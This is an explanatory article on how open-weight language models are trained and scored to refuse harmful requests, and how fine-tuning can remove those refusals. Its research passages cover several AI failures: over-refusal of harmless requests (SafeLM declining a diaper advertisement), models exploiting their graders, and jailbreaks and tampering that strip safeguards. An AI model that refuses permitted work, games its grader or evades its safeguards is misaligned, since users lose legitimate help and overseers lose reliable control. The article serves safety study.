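# Refusal training in open-weight AI models for child exploitation, cyberattack and weapons requests, and whether it survives fine-tuning

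## Open-weight models, refusals and fine-tuning

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The best known are large language models, programs that write text in reply to text. Developers train them to decline certain requests, and most include requests for sexual material involving children and for help breaking into computer systems or making weapons. A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request, and refusal training is the part of training that teaches it which requests to decline and how.

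A company that runs a model on its own servers can supplement refusal training by screening prompts and outputs and by closing the accounts of people who abuse the model. Once the weights are public, whoever holds a copy decides whether to use such safeguards. The holder can also train the model further, which can weaken or remove its refusals.

### Weights and training

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic units, and predicts the text that should follow. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Developers set them through training rather than by hand. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has about 750 billion parameters and is free to download under a permissive licence.

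The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples, and the training software adjusts the weights whenever a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions or decline them. Developers teach it to do so in post-training, where most refusal training happens, by giving it good answers to imitate or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others.

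Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data for an ordinary purpose, such as adapting a model for legal drafting or to a minority language. Harmful fine-tuning aims to make the model comply with harmful requests. Both adjust the model's weights, the numbers set during pretraining and post-training. The tendency to refuse is held in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, not in a separate protected file, so more training can shift it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training without noticing. Researchers use the word "tampering" for any change to a model's weights or internal activity, intentional or not, that weakens its safeguards.

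People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models. Outsiders may therefore not know what went into an open-weight model, which Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* gives as a reason for buyers to be cautious. For refusals, though, access to the weights matters most, because someone who has them can repurpose the model without the training data, and a licence does little to prevent this. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Meta's models were put to Chinese military uses that their licence terms expressly forbade.

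### What a public release changes

Companies offer different levels of access to their models. The most restrictive lets people use a model only through an app. Companies may also offer programmers an interface, called an API, that lets their own software send requests to the model. Some go further and let customers fine-tune a model on the company's machines. The company keeps the weights in all these arrangements, whereas an open-weight release makes them public.

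Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why that makes the risks harder to manage. Many commercial services, for example, filter inputs or outputs with a classifier, a separate model that labels them so that the service can block the harmful ones. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, as Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have done, but the person who downloads the model chooses whether to switch it on. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still finds such add-ons useful because they guard against accidents, stop unsophisticated abusers and give people who build products a ready-made filter. They do not stop a capable person who wants to remove the filter.

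The same person can alter the model itself. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make removing them more work. Most of the research on the subject is an attempt to find out by experiment how much more.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, one of its closed models, after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but copies remain on private machines.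 The developer cannot check who is using those copies or watch for patterns of abuse, as a company can with an API, so it mostly learns of misuse from the news, if at all. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because an open model may pass between many people in several countries before it reaches the person who does harm with it.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that after release "safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply". This carries some weight as an admission because Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, co-wrote the framework. But it is slightly too strong, because the framework also recommends keeping hazardous text out of the pretraining data, and the resulting gaps in a model's knowledge are part of the released weights, just as its refusals are.

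The contrast with closed models is less sharp than it looks, because several of the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite as proof of tampering used companies' own fine-tuning services, on models whose weights were not public. Running and retraining the largest open models takes expensive hardware and skill, and Tse and colleagues infer that the risk from frontier models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. However, they also note that one competent team can strip the safeguards and publish the resulting model for anyone to download.

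Developers have published little about how their models fare under such treatment. Casper and colleagues went through the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six described some safety-minded selection of training data. Only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, came with tests of what the model would do after someone had fine-tuned it for harm. (Silence in a technical report does not prove that a developer did nothing, as Casper and colleagues say themselves.)

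### Why developers publish weights anyway

The same features make open models useful and hard to police. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Researchers need the weights to study what happens inside a model, including when it refuses, because an API shows only the text it produces. Much of what is known about the fragility of refusals comes from people examining and modifying open models. Communities that no large company regards as a market can adapt a model to their own language. If anyone can run a capable model, a handful of firms and governments have less power to decide who can use AI and on what terms.

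Open-weight models also help defenders of computer networks. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than hospitals can.

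The argument turned political in July 2026 over a possible US ban on Chinese models. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter supporting open weights that Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity had signed. Anthropic, which develops closed models, replied that it had never advocated a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", as quoted in Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. Both sides have a financial interest in the outcome. CTech points out that restrictions on rivals could help OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

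The real disagreement starts with Amodei's condition, "without dangerous capabilities". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the same condition, saying that for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk. Tse and colleagues cite this judgement without the condition, an unfortunate omission in a framework about the most capable open models.

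### Knowledge, willingness and filtering

A chatbot may fail to give a useful answer to a dangerous chemistry question for at least three reasons. The model may lack the information, it may have the information but refuse to give it, or it may write a full answer that a classifier blocks before the user sees it. These cases can look much alike to the user, and public discussion of "safe" models often conflates them.

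Releasing a model's weights has different consequences for its filter, its willingness to answer harmful requests, and its knowledge. Anyone running the model can leave out the filter. Willingness comes from post-training, and later training can change it. Knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, and a person who wants to add what is missing has to find the right material and either train the model on it or include it in the prompt.

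A refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks the requested knowledge. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models word their refusals, found that 70% of refusals in its tests gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, and only 1% cited inability. Stated reasons are also weak evidence of what is going on inside a model, but the pattern fits the usual assumption that models that refuse are far more often unwilling to answer than unable to.

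Evaluators try to measure a model's knowledge and its refusals separately. In July 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reported GLM-5.2's capabilities and safeguards as separate findings. To test knowledge without triggering refusals, researchers commonly use harmless multiple-choice questions that only someone with the relevant expertise would get right. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis from the research group FAR.AI, used chemistry questions of this kind and found that two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, answered 70–75% correctly. These scores don't measure how often the models refuse dangerous requests.

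### Capability times willingness

The two measurements combine in a simple way:

correct harmful help ≈ capability × willingness

Capability here means the share of dangerous technical questions the model would answer correctly if it tried, and willingness means the share of such requests it complies with. For example, a hypothetical model with 60% capability and 2% willingness gives correct help on 1.2% of requests. Raising willingness to 90% increases that to 54%, or 45 times as much, without teaching the model anything new. Raising capability to 90% instead, with willingness still at 2%, increases it only to 1.8%.

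A classifier that filters the model's answers adds a third factor, the share of harmful answers it lets through. If that share is one in twenty, the 54% falls to 2.7%. This is a strong defence on a company's server, even if the model's refusals have failed, but people who run the model on their own machines can remove the filter.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its accuracy on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security by its rate of compliance with 1,111 open-ended harmful requests. In the models tested, the difference in this score between versions with and without safeguards grew with model size. This is to be expected, because when a model complies with nearly every request, its score depends almost entirely on its accuracy, and larger models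 tend to be more accurate. Open models are also catching up with closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put their lag at less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at several months for the most advanced open models.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is a proxy. A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such collection, and publishing one could itself be hazardous. The measure uses four-option questions, so a model with no relevant knowledge would still get about a quarter right by guessing.

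The larger problem is that multiplying the two rates assumes they are independent, and they are not. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 dangerous questions correctly and complies with 2. It gives two correct answers if both are among the 60, and none if both are among the other 40. The product, 1.2, is only an estimate between those outcomes. If the model complies with 90, the true number must lie between 50 and 60, so the product, 54, is close. In relative terms, the formula is therefore least reliable for a model that refuses most dangerous requests and fairly good for one that has lost its refusals.

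Breaking down a model's refusals sometimes makes it less accurate. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes an early experiment in which accuracy fell by as much as 92%, though newer work finds that the loss has almost vanished in recent models. Fine-tuning can also make a model more capable, so Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it rather than by its performance at release.

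For weapons and cyberattacks, the important measure is uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could find without it. A correct answer that is also in standard textbooks provides none. Scoring answers for correctness works least well for sexual material involving children, because there is no right answer to score. The text or image is itself the harm, so nearly everything depends on whether the model will produce it.

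Models sometimes comply with only part of a request. The models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* complied fully with 17% of requests and partially with another 4%, and whether a partial answer counts as a refusal depends on the scorer.

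## How models are trained to refuse and how refusals are scored

Refusal training starts with a written policy that sets out which requests a model should decline, answer in full or answer only in part. Developers collect prompts that test the policy, produce good responses to them and train the model on these examples, usually in two or three stages. They then score the model, often with a grader given the same policy.

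### Policy and prompts

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) sums up the company's policy in a sentence: the model should refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law, but not requests that are merely sensitive or controversial. OpenAI has a separate specification for each category of request, such as erotic content, privacy or illicit wrongdoing, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Each specification draws a line between safe and unsafe output.

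NVIDIA, which publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, assigns a type of response to every safety prompt in its training data. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the company infers the type from the prompt's category, its other labels and the output of several small classifiers that check for risks such as self-harm. The model may have to refuse with a brief explanation, answer the harmless part of a request and ignore the rest, or offer a helpline, since a plain refusal would be a poor response to someone who mentions suicide.

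The harmful prompts come partly from public collections. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used four, two about harmful content and two about common jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. It balanced these with safe prompts, without which a model can do well in training by refusing anything that contains an alarming word.

Models sometimes decline a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which researchers call over-refusal. *FORTRESS*, by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" threads in Python, a routine task. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports two cases from SafeLM, a safety-trained model. It refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the ground that the style was inappropriate, and it refused to design a diaper advertisement on the ground that it would not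 help with anything about children's products.

The harmless prompts reduce over-refusal most when they closely resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to cues that a model has come to associate with harm, such as the words "inject", "drop" and "execute", which are also ordinary terms in database programming. The researchers extracted such cues from a harmful training set and built 248 harmless examples around them. Training with these examples produced less over-refusal than training with about 22,000 general-purpose ones.

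### Supervised training

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good responses. The training software splits each response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and asks how likely the model was to produce each one. For a prompt x and a response made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss to minimise is

loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gives the next correct token, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and Σ sums the terms over the whole response. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and strongly negative when it is close to 0, so lowering the loss makes the good response more likely. The software averages the loss over a training set. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes this set as a mix of ordinary prompts with answers and toxic prompts with refusals.

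The formula is the same for refusals as for any other text the model is trained to imitate, including any text a later user of the weights chooses to train it on.

Models can learn to refuse from few examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work in which a training set with about 5% refusals was often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used 4,000 safety examples alongside 822,000 examples of conversations in which the model uses software tools. Such results are weaker evidence of how well refusals hold up when someone rewords a request, since the 95% figure is for toxic prompts in general, not the most deceptive ones.

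How the loss is averaged also affects how much a refusal counts. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super in two supervised stages. The first stage averaged the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so long responses dominated. The second averaged it within each conversation and then across conversations. In a batch with a 50-token refusal and a 4,950-token solution to a maths problem, the refusal carries 1% of the weight under the first method and half under the second. NVIDIA made the change because the model had become worse at giving short answers to long inputs, not to improve safety, but refusals should also benefit because they are usually short.

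### Preference training

Supervised training shows a model only responses to imitate, while preference training gives it two responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a harmful prompt, the preferred response might be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer. For a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, the refusal is the rejected response. NVIDIA's preference data for Nemotron 3 Nano include both kinds of pair, so training penalises over-refusal as well as unsafe answers.

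Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a widely used way to train on such pairs. Its loss for one pair is

loss = − log σ( β log( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) )

The terms have the following meanings:

- x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one.
- p(y⁺|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole preferred response, and p(y⁻|x) is the same for the rejected response.
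- p₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model as supervised training left it. Each ratio therefore shows how far training has moved the model from its starting point.
- β is a positive number that sets how closely the model stays to the reference copy. With a larger β, a small shift is enough to bring the loss down.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

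At the start of training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training makes the refusal four times as likely as before and the harmful answer a quarter as likely, the expression inside σ becomes 0.5 × (1.39 + 1.39) = 1.39. Since σ(1.39) is about 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.22.

The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other, so it can fall even if both become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the refusal it saw in training. The loss also doesn't depend on how bad the rejected answer was, so a pair with a mildly careless answer counts the same as a pair with a dangerous one unless the developer weights them differently.

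### Reinforcement learning against a grader

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses and a second model learns to predict their choices, so it can grade far more text than people could read. A developer can also have the grader check whether each response follows the policy.

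xAI used this stage to sharpen the line between refusing and answering, by training Grok 4.20 on both benign and harmful queries. For NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, safety was one subject among many in a single reinforcement stage that also covered mathematics, coding, search and office work.

The approach depends on the grader. While training Nemotron 3 Ultra for conversation, NVIDIA found that larger and more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the model that graded them, especially when the grader was smaller. Graders that reason before they score reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained, so the company built a larger grader and trained it on more data. A model trained to refuse can exploit its grader in the same way, by learning whatever wording the grader accepts.

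### Reasoning about the policy

The methods so far use the policy to produce examples or scores but don't show the model the policy itself, so it has to infer the rules from cases. In December 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of the policy and trains it to reason about that text before answering.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained a reasoning model to follow its safety policy. OpenAI began with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It inserted the relevant part of the policy into the instructions that precede each conversation and had a model write out its reasoning and an answer. A grader with access to the policy discarded poor examples. OpenAI then deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the user's requests, the reasoning that cites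 the policy, and the answers. Because the model had to reproduce that reasoning without being shown the policy, it learned the rules. A final stage of reinforcement learning also used a grader with access to the policy. Neither stage required people to write or label answers.

OpenAI compared o1, a model it had trained this way, with GPT-4o and with leading models from Anthropic and Google. It used StrongREJECT, which combines harmful requests with known jailbreaks, and XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The o1 model refused more jailbreaks without refusing more harmless prompts, whereas developers at the time usually improved one at the expense of the other. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the method, because o1 differed from the other models in many ways besides its safety training.

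Deliberative alignment has since spread to open-weight models. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, and NVIDIA adapted it for Nemotron 3 Super. NVIDIA generated a short piece of reasoning about why a prompt might be unsafe and what limits should apply, generated a response from that reasoning, and then filtered out unsafe responses with a classifier. OpenAI has also published gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier that applies a policy the developer supplies at the time of use. The developer can change that policy without retraining the classifier, whereas deliberative alignment stores the rules in the model's weights.

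*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared training of this kind with ordinary supervised training and with ORPO, a relative of direct preference optimisation that needs no reference copy. The study tested each method on three small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and examined how the models computed their refusals. Training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of internal computation in all three. But no method achieved all three of the researchers' goals: refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and safety behaviour that a developer could correct with small, targeted edits.

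That last property is a mixed blessing in an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights could make the same edits.

### From hard refusals to safe completions

This training can still leave a model choosing between full help and outright refusal. That works for plainly malicious requests, but much less well for dual-use requests, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Yuan and colleagues show OpenAI's o3 model fully answering a neutrally worded question about setting off pyrotechnics, then refusing a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

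In August 2025 OpenAI introduced an alternative, safe completions, with GPT-5. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, describes the change as a move from judging the user's input to judging the model's output. The supervised stage teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, general guidance that leaves out operational detail, and a polite refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement stage, two graders score every response between 0 and 1, and the reward is

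reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness covers both doing what the user asked and serving the user's wider interests, such as by suggesting a lawful substitute. For example, a detailed answer to a risky question that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety would get a reward of 0. A curt refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 would get 0.1, and careful general guidance with scores of 0.6 and 1 would get 0.6, so training favours the guidance.

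Multiplying the scores works less well for minor violations. If the detailed answer breaks the policy only slightly and scores 0.7 for safety, its reward is 0.63, which is higher than the reward for the guidance. OpenAI's severity penalties keep large violations from being rewarded, but a very helpful response with a small violation can still score higher than a compliant one.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit wrongdoing, which had depended on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The policy now depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, so the model may give a broad overview of some subjects it would once have refused to discuss. The model should still refuse a user who states an intention to do harm.

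To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which is more realistic but less controlled. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and graded four responses to each. In the matched pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on malicious ones, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit acts. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

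The scoring scale exaggerates the gains in helpfulness. On malicious prompts, the matched safe-completion model gained more than a full point on a four-point scale, but a hard refusal gets the lowest mark by definition, and a refusal that adds some safety advice gets a higher one even if the user learns nothing they wanted to know. Human reviewers provide better evidence because they applied their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the matched model's safe completions as safe, against 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

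GPT-5's unsafe responses were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A simple count of unsafe responses would not capture this difference.

### What open-weight developers disclose

GPT-5 and Grok 4.20 are both closed models, but xAI's model card for Grok 4.20 has one of the clearest short descriptions of refusal training from start to finish. xAI fine-tuned the model on examples that reason about the refusal policy, then applied reinforcement learning, and used techniques similar to safe completions in certain domains. It mixed synthetic data with data from real use and had the model generate attacks. The finished model answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests in conversation, and about 1% when a jailbreak accompanied them. Its violation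 rate was 30% on AgentHarm, which tests whether models carry out malicious tasks with software tools. Outsiders can't download the weights, so they can't test whether the refusals would survive further training.

Researchers often have limited information about how the developer of an open-weight model trained it to refuse. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names deliberative alignment as the method and reports that the company filtered hazardous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material out of the pretraining data. It describes the safety training in a few sentences and gives neither the policy text nor the number of examples. OpenAI also reports that it put no direct training pressure on the models' written reasoning, so that developers could monitor it for misbehaviour. This presumably refers to reinforcement learning, because deliberative alignment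 does train on written reasoning in its supervised stage.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), which covers an open-weight model from July 2026, describes even less. It mentions data filtering for safety and unspecified "mitigations" before release. It gives more detail about test results.

NVIDIA discloses more than the other developers. It names the prompt collections it used, explains how it generated the responses and, for Nemotron 3 Nano, released most of its training data. For Nemotron 3 Ultra it used about 135,000 safety examples: 45,000 in English and about 15,000 each in German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. It produced the non-English examples by machine translation, translated them back into English, and discarded the 10–15% in each language that differed too much from the original. If Nemotron refuses less reliably in one language, outside researchers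 can use these details to start investigating why.

### What counts as a refusal

A scorer can count how often a model refuses harmful requests, count how often it answers harmless ones, or judge how harmful its responses are. A model can score well on the first measure by refusing everything, or on the second by refusing nothing. Judging harm is more informative, but the scores depend on who or what does the judging.

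Early tests detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry". Knight and colleagues point out that a model may apologise in its opening paragraph and comply in the next. *RefusalBench* (2026) argues that refusal rates put leading models in the wrong order on prompts about biological research, but it still counts refusals partly by scanning the first 600 characters of a response for strong refusal phrases. It also counts empty responses and those blocked by the provider's filter as refusals, so the result reflects the provider's service as well as the model. To check the method, the researchers wrote 15 prompts that any well-calibrated model should refuse at least 95% of the time, which means that a model that answers even one of them scores 93% and fails.

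Most recent tests use a language model as judge. OpenAI's graders for gpt-oss check whether a response is "not unsafe" under its policy, so a response can pass without being a refusal. If a model responds to a harmful request with general safety advice, a scorer that looks for refusal phrases may record compliance, OpenAI's grader should pass the response, and a judge that measures the amount of harmful detail should score it near zero.

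Knight and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, designed FORTRESS to measure harmful detail more exactly. Its public version contains 500 adversarial prompts written by specialists in attacking models. Of these, 180 are about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, 132 are about political violence and terrorism, and 188 are about crime and fraud. Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each prompt to assess the response, such as whether it names specific materials. Three language models from different companies answer each question, and the majority answer is used. A response's risk score is the percentage of "yes" answers, and a model's risk score is the average over all prompts.

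Every adversarial prompt is paired with a benign prompt on a similar subject, such as a question about the history of a crime instead of a request for a plan to repeat it. A cheaper judge counts how many of the benign prompts the model refuses, which gives the over-refusal score.

The judge models agreed with people about 89% of the time. The panel of three scored 92.98 on F1, a combined measure of missed harms and false alarms, only slightly above the best single judge's 92.90. A panel also ensures that no developer's model is the only judge of its own answers.

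In the original 2025 tests, open-weight models differed widely. Llama 3.1 405B had a risk score of 22.65 and refused 5% of the benign prompts, whereas DeepSeek R1 had a risk score of 78.05 and refused 0.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, had the lowest risk score of the 26 models tested, 14.09, but refused the most benign prompts, 21.8%. Knight and colleagues also calculated the risk score for an attacker who takes the most harmful response to each prompt from any of the models. It was 89, which suggests that one developer's caution offers little protection if the attacker can use another company's model.

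FORTRESS has limits that its creators acknowledge. It uses single prompts rather than conversations, and its prompt writers are experts in attacking models but not in building weapons. It also leaves out offensive cyber operations and child safety, so a good score is not evidence of how a model handles either.

Some larger collections test only for over-refusal. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses several of them alongside FORTRESS, including OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe prompts that cautious models tend to refuse, and PHTest, whose harmless prompts contain words associated with danger. They are meant to distinguish a model that has become better at recognising harm from one that just refuses more often.

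### One set of scores, two rankings

The Inkling card shows how much the choice of test matters. Thinking Machines Lab reports StrongREJECT and FORTRESS scores for nine models, six with open weights and three closed. It presents FORTRESS with higher numbers as better, so a model's adversarial score is 100 minus its risk score and its benign score is 100 minus its over-refusal score. (The reversal invites mistakes. Inkling's 78.0 is a good result, and DeepSeek R1's 78.05 in the original paper was the worst of all.)

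All nine models score between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, so the benchmark barely distinguishes them. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling both score 98.6% on it, but on the adversarial half of FORTRESS they score 36.0% and 78.0%, respectively. A likely reason is that StrongREJECT relies on jailbreaks that developers have known about for years, while people wrote the FORTRESS prompts to get past the models of spring 2025.

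The next table shows the FORTRESS scores with two possible averages. One weights the adversarial and benign scores equally, and the other gives the adversarial score three quarters of the weight.

| Model | Adversarial | Benign | Equal weights | Three quarters on adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0 | 95.9 | 87.0 | 82.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6 | 90.5 | 84.1 | 80.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 71.3 | 90.0 | 80.7 | 76.0 |
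| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6 | 97.2 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.1 | 98.3 | 76.2 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0 | 98.5 | 67.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4 | 98.1 | 90.3 | 86.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0 | 55.1 | 75.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 65.2 | 98.0 | 81.6 | 73.4 |

Claude Fable 5 is by far the hardest of the nine models to misuse on this test, but it also refuses nearly half of the benign prompts. When the adversarial and benign scores are weighted equally, Inkling scores more than 11 points higher than Fable 5. With three quarters of the weight on the adversarial score, Fable 5 leads with 85.8 (0.75 × 96.0 + 0.25 × 55.1) to Inkling's 82.5 (0.75 × 78.0 + 0.25 × 95.9). The two models tie when the adversarial score has about 69% of the weight.

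The right weight depends on how much worse it is to help an attacker than to turn away a student or a chemist, which no calculation can settle. The results show a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but some models handle it better than others. GPT 5.6 Sol avoids most of it and ranks first with either set of weights.

The prompts in the benign column were chosen because they closely resemble harmful ones, so Fable 5's 55.1% does not mean that it refuses nearly half of everyday requests. In adversarial scoring, a response that satisfies one of five rubric questions adds 20 points of risk for that prompt, and one that satisfies all five adds 100. Inkling's adversarial score of 78.0% is therefore not the percentage of harmful prompts it refused.

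Scores from different reports are harder to compare. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) also uses FORTRESS, but with a single language model as judge instead of the original panel. It reports an adversarial score of 58.4 for the model alone and 67.0 with a system message, a set of standing instructions that the company's service adds to every conversation. Anyone running downloaded weights can leave out this message, as they can leave out a filter, so the score without it is more relevant for an open-weight model.

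### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tried to make these measurements comparable in December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index made up of five tests. Four of them, FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA, adapt public tests. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse when faced with common adversarial techniques.

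The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, including child sexual exploitation, offensive cyber operations and CBRN weapons. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is more a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This makes the scores less ambiguous but excludes many of the requests that are hardest to classify.

Artificial Analysis calculates the score by combining the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. It includes the harmless requests because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. It gives refusals more weight, citing the seriousness of the harms. A choice like this can change which of two models ranks higher, as the FORTRESS figures show.

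For the index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever protections those services include, and runs open-weight models locally without any external classifier. It does this to simulate what a motivated person would encounter. The scores are a fair comparison of what each release exposes to misuse, but a poor comparison of refusal training, because filters may account for part of a closed model's score but not an open model's.

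## Requests involving child sexual exploitation

The rule against producing sexual material about children is simpler than the rules for chemistry or computer security. Nobody has a legitimate need for the material, so developers don't have to weigh an offender's request against a student's. However, the rule is harder to test, because making or keeping the output is a crime in most countries.

### What the policies cover

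OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) sets out the company's policy, which bans child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether or not AI generated any part of it, and grooming, which means winning a child's trust in order to abuse them. The policy also bans sexual roleplay involving minors and fiction that puts them in sexual situations. Developers who build apps on OpenAI's models must follow it too.

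Advice to offenders falls under a general ban on exploiting or endangering anyone under 18. In the UK, a 2015 law also made it an offence to possess guidance on abusing children sexually, so a user could not lawfully keep such guidance if a model produced it. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will extend the offence to guidance on creating abuse images.

Models still need to be able to discuss child sexual exploitation. A survivor may ask how to report abuse from years ago, and a teacher may ask what grooming looks like. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* advises developers that if a child reports sexual images of themselves on a platform, the service should direct the child to organisations that can get the images removed or blocked. Moderators and investigators also need help. *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, notes that automatic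 summaries of text and images can speed up the sorting of cases.

Crude filters can block legitimate requests. OpenAI's guidance suggests that developers block or refuse CSAM-related keywords, but a survivor's question may contain the same words as an offender's. A note in the guidance's own source file turns off an automatic profanity check because the page necessarily discusses sexual abuse. SafeLM's refusal to design a diaper advertisement was a similar false positive.

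### Limits on testing

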